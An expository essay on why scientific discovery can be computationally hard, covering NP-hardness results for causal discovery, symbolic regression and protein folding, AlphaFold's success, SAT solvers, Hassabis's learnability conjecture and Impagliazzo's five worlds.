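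Stark (2018), in *Learning optimal quantum models is NP-hard*, asks how hard it is to build a quantum model of a system with no prior knowledge of it. The input is the exact outcome probabilities for some pairings of a state the laboratory can prepare with a measurement it can make. The task is to find the quantum description with the fewest dimensions that reproduces those probabilities. The dimension is the number of states that one measurement can tell apart without error, which is two for an electron's spin. Minimizing it matters because a model with one dimension for each prepared state can fit any such data but predicts nothing about the untested pairings.

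Stark's proof starts from the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. It turns the network into a table of probabilities, all of them 0 or 1, that a three-dimensional model can reproduce if and only if such a colouring exists. Even deciding whether three dimensions are enough is therefore NP-hard. Stark adds that this holds "in the absence of physical heuristics". For example, a physicist who knows she is measuring the spin of a single electron does not have to search for the dimension.

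Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Kepler did this when he tried various ovals on the positions of Mars before settling on an ellipse. Several papers had called the problem NP-hard without proving it. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) gave what they believed was the first proof, and *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) gives another that covers nested formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). Three symbols and ten uses of the four arithmetic operations allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ formulas, but a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, yet computers sort long lists quickly.

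Heuristics for symbolic regression do well with plenty of clean data. A program called AI-Feynman recovered all 100 laws in a collection drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures when given 100,000 noiseless observations of each, according to *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023). In a later test with ten slightly noisy observations per law, it recovered 40 of 81. The drop probably comes more from missing information than from hard computation, since many formulas fit ten noisy points about equally well.

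### Causes

Many sciences look for causes rather than equations. Researchers often draw a causal theory as a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Two variables allow three such graphs, since the arrow can point either way or be absent. Three variables allow 25, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

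The Bayesian networks of the previous section are graphs of this kind with probabilities attached. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the best-scoring network for a data set is NP-hard, even if no variable has more than two arrows pointing to it. His proof used an artificial scoring rule and a data set with a single record, so it left open whether plentiful data would make the task easy.

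Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) show in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that unlimited data does not, in general, make it easy to find the theory that fits. Their searcher knows the exact probability of every combination of values, as if she had infinite data, and can consult an oracle that instantly tells her whether two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. Finding the network with the fewest numerical parameters that reproduces the probabilities exactly is still NP-hard, even if each variable may have at most three direct causes.

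Their proof depends on hidden causes. It starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to find the smallest number of streets to close on a map of one-way streets so that nobody can drive in a circle. Each street becomes a small group of variables, two of which share a cause that the searcher cannot observe. Her network has to account for the hidden cause with an arrow between these two variables. One direction needs fewer parameters than the other, but if she chooses it for every street, the arrows may form a loop. She then has to reverse some of them, which adds parameters, and the arrows reversed in the smallest network show which streets to close.

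Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, point out that a causal theory can mark a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow instead of imitating it in this way. The double-headed arrow takes fewer parameters than either one-way arrow. The searcher then has no direction to choose, and the reduction from the street problem fails. They set a slightly different task, which is to recover every causal relation that can be determined from the pattern of independence among the observed variables. They assume that each variable has at most k neighbours in the graph. They also assume "faithfulness", meaning that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel.

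Without hidden causes, a standard method called PC solves this task efficiently. It begins with a link between every pair of variables. For each pair, it looks for a small set of other variables that makes the two independent when held fixed, and if it finds one, it removes the link. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together, but not among days of the same temperature, so the method removes the link between them. It then works out the directions of as many arrows as it can. If each variable has at most three neighbours, it only has to try sets of up to three variables:

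| Variables | Possible graphs | Independence tests needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 80 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4,185 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁷² | 187,720 |

In general, the number of tests grows no faster than N^(k+2), where N is the number of variables. With hidden causes, the number needed by Claassen and colleagues' method grows as N^(2(k+2)), which is much larger but still polynomial. *Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (2024) describes another class of graphs that can be recovered with a polynomial number of tests, and notes that current methods often need exponentially many for graphs in general.

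Limiting the number of causes is therefore not enough by itself to make the search efficient, as Chickering's theorem shows, but it is enough when combined with faithfulness and a suitable way of drawing hidden causes. Chickering and colleagues doubted that the assumptions behind such efficient methods would hold in most real cases. For example, if a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by the same amount through another, the data would show no connection between the two, and the method would wrongly remove a link. Independence tests on real data are also sometimes wrong, especially when many variables are held fixed, because few cases then remain to compare.

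Even perfect tests leave the direction of some causal arrows undetermined. If the data cover only A and B, no amount of observation will reveal whether A causes B or B causes A, though an experiment that changes A may settle it quickly.

### Looking for what stays the same

Another way to find causes without experiments is to compare data from several settings. A program that tells cows from camels in photographs may rely on the background, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. If 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in one collection and 70% in another, the background will predict the animal less well in the second, while body shape should predict it equally well in both. Under suitable conditions, the variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same in every setting are its direct causes.

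In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that finding such variables is NP-hard. In their problem, a researcher knows exactly how strongly all the variables vary together (their covariances) in two settings. She must decide whether some group of variables has a best linear prediction of the outcome that uses the same coefficients, not all zero, in both. Checking one group takes only a little matrix arithmetic, but sixty variables form about 10¹⁸ groups. The proof encodes satisfiability in the two tables of covariances. Gu and colleagues also show, with a proof that uses randomness, that the problem stays hard when the data determine the right answer, so the difficulty does not come from ambiguity.

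They conclude that, without prior assumptions, finding causes is fundamentally harder than finding correlations. Finding the best linear prediction in one setting only requires solving a set of linear equations. Simplicity helps less here than it did with causal graphs. The problem remains NP-hard even if each variable is correlated with only a few others, and even if every wrong group gives clearly different predictions in the two settings.

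Gu and colleagues also propose a method for avoiding the difficulty their theorem describes. It penalises each variable according to how much predictions that include it shift between settings, and the user chooses how much computation to use in calculating the penalties. A small amount is enough if the variables have a certain simple structure. With the largest amount, the method doesn't need this structure, but it again takes exponential time.

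### A general theory of why research is hard

In *The Existential Theory of Research*, Majumdar (2026) tries to combine three sources of difficulty: how scientists represent a phenomenon, how they observe it, and how they infer an explanation. In the model, the truth is a list of numbers that a few elements of some "dictionary" can describe. Scientists observe a limited number of weighted sums of those numbers, and discovery means recovering the short description from the sums.

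Each source of difficulty comes with a known result:

- A phenomenon cannot have a short description in two very different languages at once. A click at one instant takes a single number if we list 10,000 instants, but all 10,000 numbers if we write it as a sum of pure tones.
- To recover any description that uses k of N possible elements, one needs about k log(N/k) measurements. For 10 elements out of a million that is roughly 115, up to a constant factor.
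- Finding the shortest description that fits the measurements exactly is NP-hard in general.

Majumdar's main theorem is that no research method can guarantee short descriptions in incompatible languages, recovery from too few measurements, and fast exact inference in every case. This is true but follows trivially, because each of the first two guarantees is impossible by itself, and so is the third if P ≠ NP. The paper goes on to describe a three-way trade-off, but the proof does not show that giving up one guarantee makes another easier to get, which a trade-off would require.

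The paper's most useful idea is that a poor choice of language can make a simple phenomenon look complicated. A truth with a short description in one language will almost always need all d numbers of the full list in a mismatched one. Majumdar estimates the extra measurements as r log(d/r), where r is the number of elements in the description. This formula gives zero when r equals d, so it fails in the mismatched case, which it should cover. The conclusion is still right, because recovering d unrelated numbers takes d measurements.

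Majumdar defines discovery in the model as recovering short descriptions from weighted sums, but does not claim that all scientific inference has this form. In the model, the dictionary is also known in advance, whereas inventing a new one, as Newton did with force and mass, is often the hardest part of science. The model's general problem is NP-hard, but efficient methods can recover the short description from enough well-chosen measurements, so better data can make a hard computation unnecessary, as with the snapshots of Cubitt and colleagues.

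### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

The most ambitious claim of this kind is that nobody can build a humanlike mind by training on data, because the task is NP-hard. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), using a thought experiment. An engineer called Dr. Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that does slightly better than random guessing at picking behaviour a human might show. She is allowed to fail some of the time.

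The proof reduces another problem to Dr. Ingenia's. In that problem, someone has data with yes-or-no labels and is promised that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Deciding which is true is known to be intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, one could decide by running it on the labelled data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" for human minds, because their performance cannot scale up.

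Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof starts with data about human behaviour, but its reduction needs a learning method that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. Theorists have known since the 1980s that no method can do that. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but appear impossible to learn from examples. Human behaviour need not be like these functions. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar.

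Guerzhoy adds that if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs", the same proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from arbitrary data makes it harder. The result therefore gives no lower limit on the real difficulty, although the authors had described it as one.

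The proof also leaves out inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that every practical learning method has. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, which suits natural images because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A method with the right bias can succeed on structured data where a blind search would fail. Repairing the proof would require defining humanlike behaviour mathematically and showing that no practical bias fits it.

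Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, though he acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite, and human behaviour could still be intractable to learn. The other theorems leave the same gap, because they show that some data sets defeat every efficient method but not that nature produces such data sets. Cubitt and colleagues admit that the dynamics physicists meet are usually much easier to analyse than their theorem suggests, and they wonder whether some physical principle rules out the intractable kind.

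### What restriction buys

If natural laws are simpler than the worst case, scientists can restrict the search to simple laws. AI Hilbert, a program by Cory-Wright and colleagues, considers only laws that can be written as polynomial equations, meaning sums of products of the variables. It looks for a law that fits a set of measurements and follows from a set of axioms, which are also polynomial equations or inequalities.

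AI Hilbert finds a proof along with the law. Suppose the axioms are F − ma = 0, which is Newton's second law, and ar − v² = 0, which relates the acceleration a of a body moving in a circle to its speed v and the radius r. Multiplying the first equation by r and the second by m, then adding them, gives Fr − mv² = 0, the law for the force that keeps the body on the circle. The multipliers r and m serve as the proof. The program has to find both the law and the multipliers, and if it limits their degree (the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term), it has a finite number of coefficients to find. A polynomial in ten variables has at most 1,001 terms if its degree is 4, and 184,756 if its degree is 10.

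For a fixed degree, the search takes polynomial time as long as the axioms are consistent. If they contradict one another, the program must also choose which to keep, which makes the problem NP-hard. Cory-Wright and colleagues cite evidence, though, that typical cases may be easier. If the degree has no limit, they know of no polynomial-time method, so they suggest starting with a low degree and raising it step by step. The results the program has rederived include Kepler's third law, Einstein's formula for time dilation and the formula for the power that gravitational waves carry away.

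Those successes are weak evidence that the laws still to be found are simple enough. People had already discovered all of those laws, and they tend to discover the simple ones first. Cory-Wright and colleagues suggest that science has picked most of the "low-hanging fruit", including laws made of a few low-degree polynomials, and they hope their method will find more complicated ones. But its running time rises steeply with the degree of the polynomials. Some simple laws are also not polynomial. For example, the amount of a radioactive substance decays exponentially, and a polynomial can approximate that curve only over a limited time.

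The requirement that the axioms be consistent may matter more. When Einstein proposed special relativity, the accepted laws of motion and of light contradicted each other, and he had to decide which to give up. AI Hilbert's search is no longer guaranteed to be fast in such cases.

A restriction is riskier when nobody would notice that it was wrong. If AI Hilbert's limit on the degree is too low, the best law the system can find will usually fit the measurements badly or not follow from the axioms, and the user can raise the limit. With a causal method that relies on faithfulness, the user gets no such warning when two effects cancel, because the graph it returns agrees with every independence test. To discover the missing link, a scientist would have to change one of the variables and see what happened.

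## Why could protein structures be predicted when the general problem is intractable?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape soon after a cell makes it. The shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades biologists could learn a protein's shape only by measuring it, which could take years. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids looked hopeless, and Naam listed some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The hardness theorems are still true, but they concern a somewhat different problem from the one AlphaFold solved, and real proteins also seem to be easy cases.

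### Levinthal's count and the proofs on a grid

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a chain of 150 amino acids could take. About 300 of its bonds can rotate, and if each has ten distinguishable positions, the chain has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Trying a trillion shapes every second, the chain would need more than 10²⁸⁰ years to try them all, yet many real proteins fold within milliseconds. Levinthal concluded that something must guide a protein to its final shape, so that it does not have to search at random.

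A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy, as sorting is. Stronger evidence that predicting protein structures is hard came in 1998, from proofs about a simplified model with only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water (H) and those that do not (P). The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own point and neighbours in the chain on adjacent points. The best fold puts the most pairs of H's next to each other, because the water-avoiding parts of a real protein gather in its interior. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain can reach a given number of these pairs on a three-dimensional grid is NP-complete. Pierluigi Crescenzi and four colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

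Berger and Leighton started from bin packing, the problem of deciding whether items of various sizes fit into a given number of boxes. They turned the items into a chain whose H's can fill a perfect cube only if the items fit. They constructed these chains carefully for the proof, which doesn't show that any protein in a living cell is hard to fold.

### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had already measured, rather than searching through possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. Structural biologists had determined about 150,000 structures over thirty to forty years, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes, according to the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). In it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says this was "just about enough data".

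The program also uses evidence from evolution. For each new protein, AlphaFold 2, the version that won in 2020, collects related sequences from other species and looks for positions that change together. Suppose in some species a positively charged amino acid at position 20 has become negative, and a negative one at position 85 has become positive. The two probably touch in the folded protein, since opposite charges attract and a change at one position alone would have pushed them apart. The network combines many such clues with what it has learned about measured shapes to estimate the distance between each pair of amino acids. It makes these estimates consistent with one another and turns them into a position for every atom.

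Hassabis describes this as learning the patterns in amino acid sequences and then searching only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. AlphaFold 2 searches only in a loose sense, because it works out one shape and refines it in a few passes. A prediction can take seconds, and within a year DeepMind had predicted the shapes of the 200 million known proteins.

AlphaFold therefore has much more information than the theorems assume. In the grid model, the input is a single chain, with no related chains and no record of how other chains folded. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when it has less of this information, and its developers found a substantial drop for proteins with fewer than about thirty related sequences.

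### What a single predicted shape leaves out

The same blind contest, held every two years, shows how much progress has been made on the original problem. The assessors of single-chain predictions reported in 2025 that entrants in the sixteenth round had missed no fold, although the entrants still had trouble with irregular stretches and with changes of shape caused by a partner molecule. This is strong evidence, because the entrants had to submit their predictions before the measured structures became public.

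Proteins in cells move, however, and Hassabis acknowledges that AlphaFold 2 essentially predicts a static snapshot. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold. They obtained both folds for 35% of the proteins whose structures had probably been in the training data, but for only one of seven proteins outside it.

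AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with another molecule, such as a drug. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested it and three similar programs by altering a protein's binding site, the pocket that holds the other molecule. They replaced all the amino acids that formed the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of the chemical attractions that had held the molecule. The programs still put the molecule in the same place. They seem to have learned where such molecules usually sit in such proteins better than they learned the forces that hold them there.

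AlphaFold also doesn't show how often a protein misfolds, because it predicts the final structure and not the route to it. In prion diseases and several others, a protein takes a wrong shape and forms clumps. DeepMind's own database of structures carries a warning that nobody has validated the program for predicting the effects of mutations. A mutation that ruins a protein often changes only one amino acid in several hundred, so the network receives a sequence much like those of related healthy proteins.

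These tests suggest that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable for proteins that resemble those biologists have measured, and much less reliable for proteins or questions unlike anything in its training data. This is roughly what we would expect from a method that learned patterns instead of solving the general problem.

### Why proteins are easy cases

Some sequences would be hard to fold. In a random chain, the attractions between amino acids conflict, so bringing one pair together pulls another apart. Physicists call this frustration. A badly frustrated chain has many very different shapes with almost equally low energy, and to get from one to another it must pass through shapes with higher energy. It would get stuck in one of the low-energy shapes, like the soap film in Aaronson's experiment.

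In 1987 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have unusually little frustration because evolution selected for this. A protein that folds differently each time is of little use to a cell, and clumps of misfolded protein can kill the cell. The surviving sequences are mostly ones whose attractions don't conflict, so almost any step towards the final shape lowers the energy. On this account, the guidance that Levinthal was looking for comes from the selected sequences.

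Natural selection explains most of the apparent conflict. Organisms that depended on worst-case proteins would have left few descendants, so the folding seen in nature is not a solution to the worst case. If a chemist made a chain as hard to fold as the one in Berger and Leighton's proof, the molecule itself would probably fail to reach its lowest-energy shape.

People, like evolution, can produce sequences that strongly favour one shape. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature, and it folded as they had planned. There may also be a more general reason why good solutions are often simple. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that under certain conditions the best solution to an optimisation problem is more likely than others to have a short description. A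 method that tries simple candidates first would then find it sooner. Even under those conditions, the best solution to a given problem may not be simple.

The theorems also address a different problem from the one biologists want to solve. Berger and Leighton's theorem is about finding the most stable fold, whereas biologists want to know which shape a protein takes in the body. Many proteins seem to be more stable in the fibres they form when they misfold than in their working shape. So the working shape need not be the most stable one, as long as the chain can reach it quickly and it lasts long enough to be useful.

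### Tours and formulas

Engineers had already learned that problems that arise in practice can be much easier than the worst case. Gwern mentions the exact solution of a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip. William Cook and his colleagues needed about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, to find the shortest tour and prove that no other was shorter.

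Most of the work goes into proving that a tour is the shortest, as an earlier record shows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or 0.008%, longer than the shortest. They needed until May 2004 to close that gap and show that his tour was the shortest. The whole computation took about 85 processor-years.

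To prove such a bound, a program first solves an easier problem in which the salesman may, for example, travel half of one road and half of another. The answer comes quickly and can't be longer than the shortest real tour. The program then looks for a rule that every real tour obeys but this answer breaks, adds the rule, and solves the problem again. The bound rises with each rule. If it stops rising too soon, the program splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't. On some maps the cases multiply until the program runs out of time, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which maps those are.

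The best programs for satisfiability, which can handle formulas with millions of variables, also learn from failure, using a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. They set variables to true or false one at a time and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they find the few settings that caused it and add a clause that forbids the combination, which often rules out an enormous number of other attempts.

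Clause learning can still fail on small problems that a child could solve. For example, a formula might state that eleven pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only ten holes. This is obviously false, but in 1985 Armin Haken showed that the length of any proof using only the kind of step behind clause learning grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A standard solver that easily handles the formula for an industrial circuit can fail with a few dozen pigeons. One reader of *rethinking hueristica* (2024), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, wrote that programmers have little reason to care about handmade formulas that never occur in industry. Another wrote that solvers also fail often in practice, but that people rarely publish their failures. Published successes therefore make these programs look more dependable than they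 are.

Theoretical progress may likewise have no practical use. One example is the 3-SAT method that OpenAI announced in October 2026. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) used the method's published settings to calculate when it starts to do anything cleverer than trying every possibility. The version with the best bound does so only on formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

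Fortnow also explains, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the method brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will beat clause learning. Engineers therefore use clause learning, which has poor guarantees but gives good results, and have no use for the method with the better guarantee.

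### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis thinks AlphaFold's success reflects something general about nature. In his Nobel lecture he conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modeled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he explains that natural selection has shaped living things, weathering has shaped mountains, and unstable planetary orbits have disappeared over billions of years. He calls this "survival of the stablest". What remains is not random, so a neural network may be able to learn its structure and use it to guide a search.

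He allows that factoring large numbers may be an exception, unless the numbers contain patterns nobody has noticed. Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome, may be another. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules and produce complicated behaviour, are a borderline case for him, though he expects that running the rules forward would usually be efficient enough.

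In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, Hassabis explains the successes by "precompute". A neural network uses an enormous amount of computation during training to compress what it learns. Afterwards it can use this knowledge quickly and ignore most of the possibilities. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but AlphaGo examined only the lines of play that its network rated as plausible. Hassabis concludes that with enough precompute one can "seemingly" answer some very complex questions approximately optimally in polynomial time, though he still suspects that P ≠ NP.

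He looks for three features in a problem before he tries this approach:

- a huge space of combinations to search
- enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can supply more
- a clear goal to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a molecule

The need for data considerably limits where the conjecture applies. AlphaFold learned from decades of measurements, but scientists often lack comparable data for the questions they most want to answer.

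It also doesn't follow that a problem can be learned just because it has structure. Factoring has structure, and Shor's quantum method works by finding a repeating pattern in it. To factor 15, one can divide the powers of 2 by 15 and keep only the remainders, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Halfway through a cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors. For a number with hundreds of digits, the sequence still repeats, but the cycle is so long that no known classical method can find its length in a reasonable time. As far as anyone knows, a classical learner couldn't do so either, even though the sequence is perfectly regular.

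Selection can also work against predictability. Influenza viruses leave more descendants when their surfaces change in ways the immune system is not prepared for. A machine may still be able to predict these changes, but the viruses' survival is not evidence that it can.

Computers are physical objects, so the output of a good cipher is a pattern that a physical object produces. If secure ciphers exist, the conjecture is false unless "nature" excludes such devices, an exclusion Hassabis seems to intend. He says he and a few colleagues have been considering whether to define a new class of problems that this kind of network can solve. Without such a definition, the conjecture is hard to refute, because its defenders could blame any failure on too little data or decide that the system was not natural enough.

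### The limits of precomputation

A trained network's quick answers don't show that the general problem is in P, which would require a polynomial-time algorithm that gives exact answers for every input of every size. AlphaFold gives approximate answers for proteins that mostly resemble those in its training data. AlphaGo plays on a board of fixed size, and theorems about how difficulty grows with board size don't apply to a single size.

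Long before neural networks succeeded, complexity theorists were studying a form of precomputation they call advice. For each input size n, the computer receives one string that it may use for every input of that size. Any amount of earlier computation, even an infinite amount, can go into producing the string, but its length must grow no faster than a fixed power of n. The trained weights of a network are advice of this kind. A table of all the answers would be far too long to qualify. For proteins of 100 amino acids alone, it would need 20¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹³⁰, whereas AlphaFold 2 has roughly 90 million weights.

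In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that polynomial-size advice cannot solve every NP problem unless a larger family of problems, the polynomial hierarchy, has only finitely many distinct levels. The first level is NP, where the question is whether there is some y that passes a quick test. Questions at the second level can put "there is" before "for every", such as whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output as a given one for every input. Each further level adds another alternation, as when a chess player asks whether she has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on. A finite number of levels would be very surprising, because most theorists believe that each level contains problems that the levels below it don't.

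The main idea of the proof is to swap the order of "for every" and "there is" in a question such as "for every x, is there a y that passes the test?" If a network of modest size could solve all NP problems of the relevant size, it could find a suitable y for any x, one bit at a time. The question would then have the same answer as "is there a network of modest size that, for every x, finds a y that passes the test?" Any wrong y the network produces would fail the test, so the new question doesn't assume that the network is correct. Repeating this swap reduces any fixed number of alternations to two, so the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level.

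Karp and Lipton's theorem implies that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no amount of training can compress the exact solutions of all NP problems into networks of polynomial size. It still allows a network that is right about most inputs, nearly right, or right about everything that occurs in nature. Hassabis claims no more than this for AlphaFold and AlphaGo, so his account of precompute is compatible with the theorem. But the theorem does mean that when precompute succeeds, it must be partly because of the inputs.

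### Five worlds and Optiland

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists can prove about hard problems. He imagined a schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later one of the greatest mathematicians, with a problem he can't solve.

| World | What is true there | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | No. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check. |
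| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Hardly. Finding a hard problem takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. |
| Pessiland | People can easily create hard problems, but not together with their solutions | Yes, but the teacher doesn't know the answer either. |
| Minicrypt | People can create hard problems together with their solutions, but public-key codes are impossible | Yes, and the teacher can then show the class the answer. |
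| Cryptomania | Two people can agree on a secret while others listen | Yes. The teacher and a favourite pupil can choose a problem aloud that both can answer and Gauss can't. |

Most specialists believe that we live in Cryptomania, since internet encryption relies on public-key codes and nobody has publicly broken the main ones. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out little more than Algorithmica. Specialists disagree about how soon such a proof might come. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a related algebraic conjecture in November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says "don't hold your breath" to anyone who expects AI to settle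 the question soon.

Fortnow calls a sixth possibility Optiland. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he describes it as a world where AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. Optiland looks like Heuristica and Cryptomania at once, which is impossible as Impagliazzo defined them, because codes need problems that are hard on average. In his 2024 post, Fortnow resolves this by distinguishing problems that are solvable in practice from those that are easy on average. "On average" covers every collection of inputs that someone can generate efficiently, including the keys of a cipher, while "in practice" covers only the inputs that people happen to need solved. Experts on satisfiability solvers suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard. He admits that no one has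 turned this into mathematics.

By November 2026 he thought few uses for P = NP remained, and he asked what it would allow, apart from breaking codes, that people could not already do by other means. One answer is certainty. If P = NP and the method were fast enough, checking the Swedish tour would not have taken fourteen months. Another is learning without a suitable bias. In a 1994 paper, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a program able to learn any small circuit from examples could also break public-key codes. Optiland therefore cannot have both secure codes and a learner that succeeds on all data that a short computation can generate. Its learners must rely on data that is easier to learn from.

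The codes may not stay safe either. Their security depends on unproved conjectures that particular problems, such as factoring, have no fast solution, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule one out. Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) raises the worry that AI could break the codes, and opens with mathematical problems that AI has recently solved. If AI did break the main codes in use, people would lose the security that Optiland promises, though they might replace some of the codes with others based on different problems.

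### Hard even on typical inputs

Random inputs can be hard even if nobody designed them to be. The best-studied examples come from spin glasses, alloys such as copper with a little manganese. Each manganese atom acts as a small magnet that can point up or down. Some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways, depending on the distance between them. These requirements conflict, just as the attractions do in a random chain of amino acids. For example, if every pair among three atoms has lower energy when its atoms point opposite ways, at least one pair must still point the same way and have higher energy.

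Finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a spin glass is NP-hard in general, and the alloy does not reach it. It gets stuck in arrangements with higher energy, sometimes for longer than any experiment lasts. This does not contradict Hassabis's conjecture, which is about patterns that occur in nature, because the best arrangement does not occur there. But an engineer with an equally random scheduling problem wants the best schedule, and evolution has not made that problem easier.

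*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022) reviews what theorists know about typical cases. In the standard model, each atom has a value of +1 or −1, and every group of p atoms adds an energy equal to the product of their values times a random number. If a widely believed conjecture holds, an efficient method for pairs (p = 2) gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest energy, so random problems are not always hard to solve approximately.

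For groups of four, six or any larger even number, there is an obstacle called the overlap gap. The overlap of two arrangements is 1 if they are identical or exact opposites, and 0 if they agree on exactly half the atoms. With near certainty, no two arrangements close enough to the best have an overlap within a certain range between 0 and 1.

This defeats many methods because they are stable, meaning that their answers shift only slightly when the random numbers do. If all the random numbers are changed gradually until none of the original ones remain, a stable method starts from one arrangement and ends at an almost unrelated one. The overlap between its current answer and its first answer falls from 1 to nearly 0 without any jumps, so it passes through a range of values that the overlap between two near-best arrangements never takes, even when the two belong to different stages of the change.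 The method must therefore have failed to find a near-best arrangement at some stage.

The argument applies to a simulation of the warm alloy's motion, several of the best methods known and some quantum methods. It should also apply to any neural network that is stable in this sense, however long it was trained. Gamarnik and colleagues caution that it doesn't apply to every efficient method, and that nobody can yet show these problems are hard by assuming only that P ≠ NP.

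They also consider a version closer to science, in which the random numbers hide a signal. Suppose N unknown quantities, each +1 or −1, determine a table of measurements. Each entry is the product of three of the quantities, multiplied by the strength of the signal, plus random noise. If the signal is very weak, the table does not contain enough information to recover the quantities. If it is strong, a fast method recovers them. In between, the table contains enough information, but every known way to extract it takes far too long. Fast methods need a signal roughly N^(1/4) times as strong as the weakest recoverable one, which is ten times as strong for 10,000 quantities. Unless someone finds a faster method, a scientist in that middle range would do better to measure again than to think harder. With 10,000 quantities, measuring the whole table a hundred times and averaging the results would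 make the noise ten times smaller, which is enough for a fast method to work.

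## How far can simulation replace measurement?

Since 1926, physicists have known the equation that governs the electrons in atoms. In principle, a computer could use it to work out the properties of any molecule or material before anyone makes it. If these simulations were fast and reliable enough, researchers could skip many experiments, and for some properties they already do.

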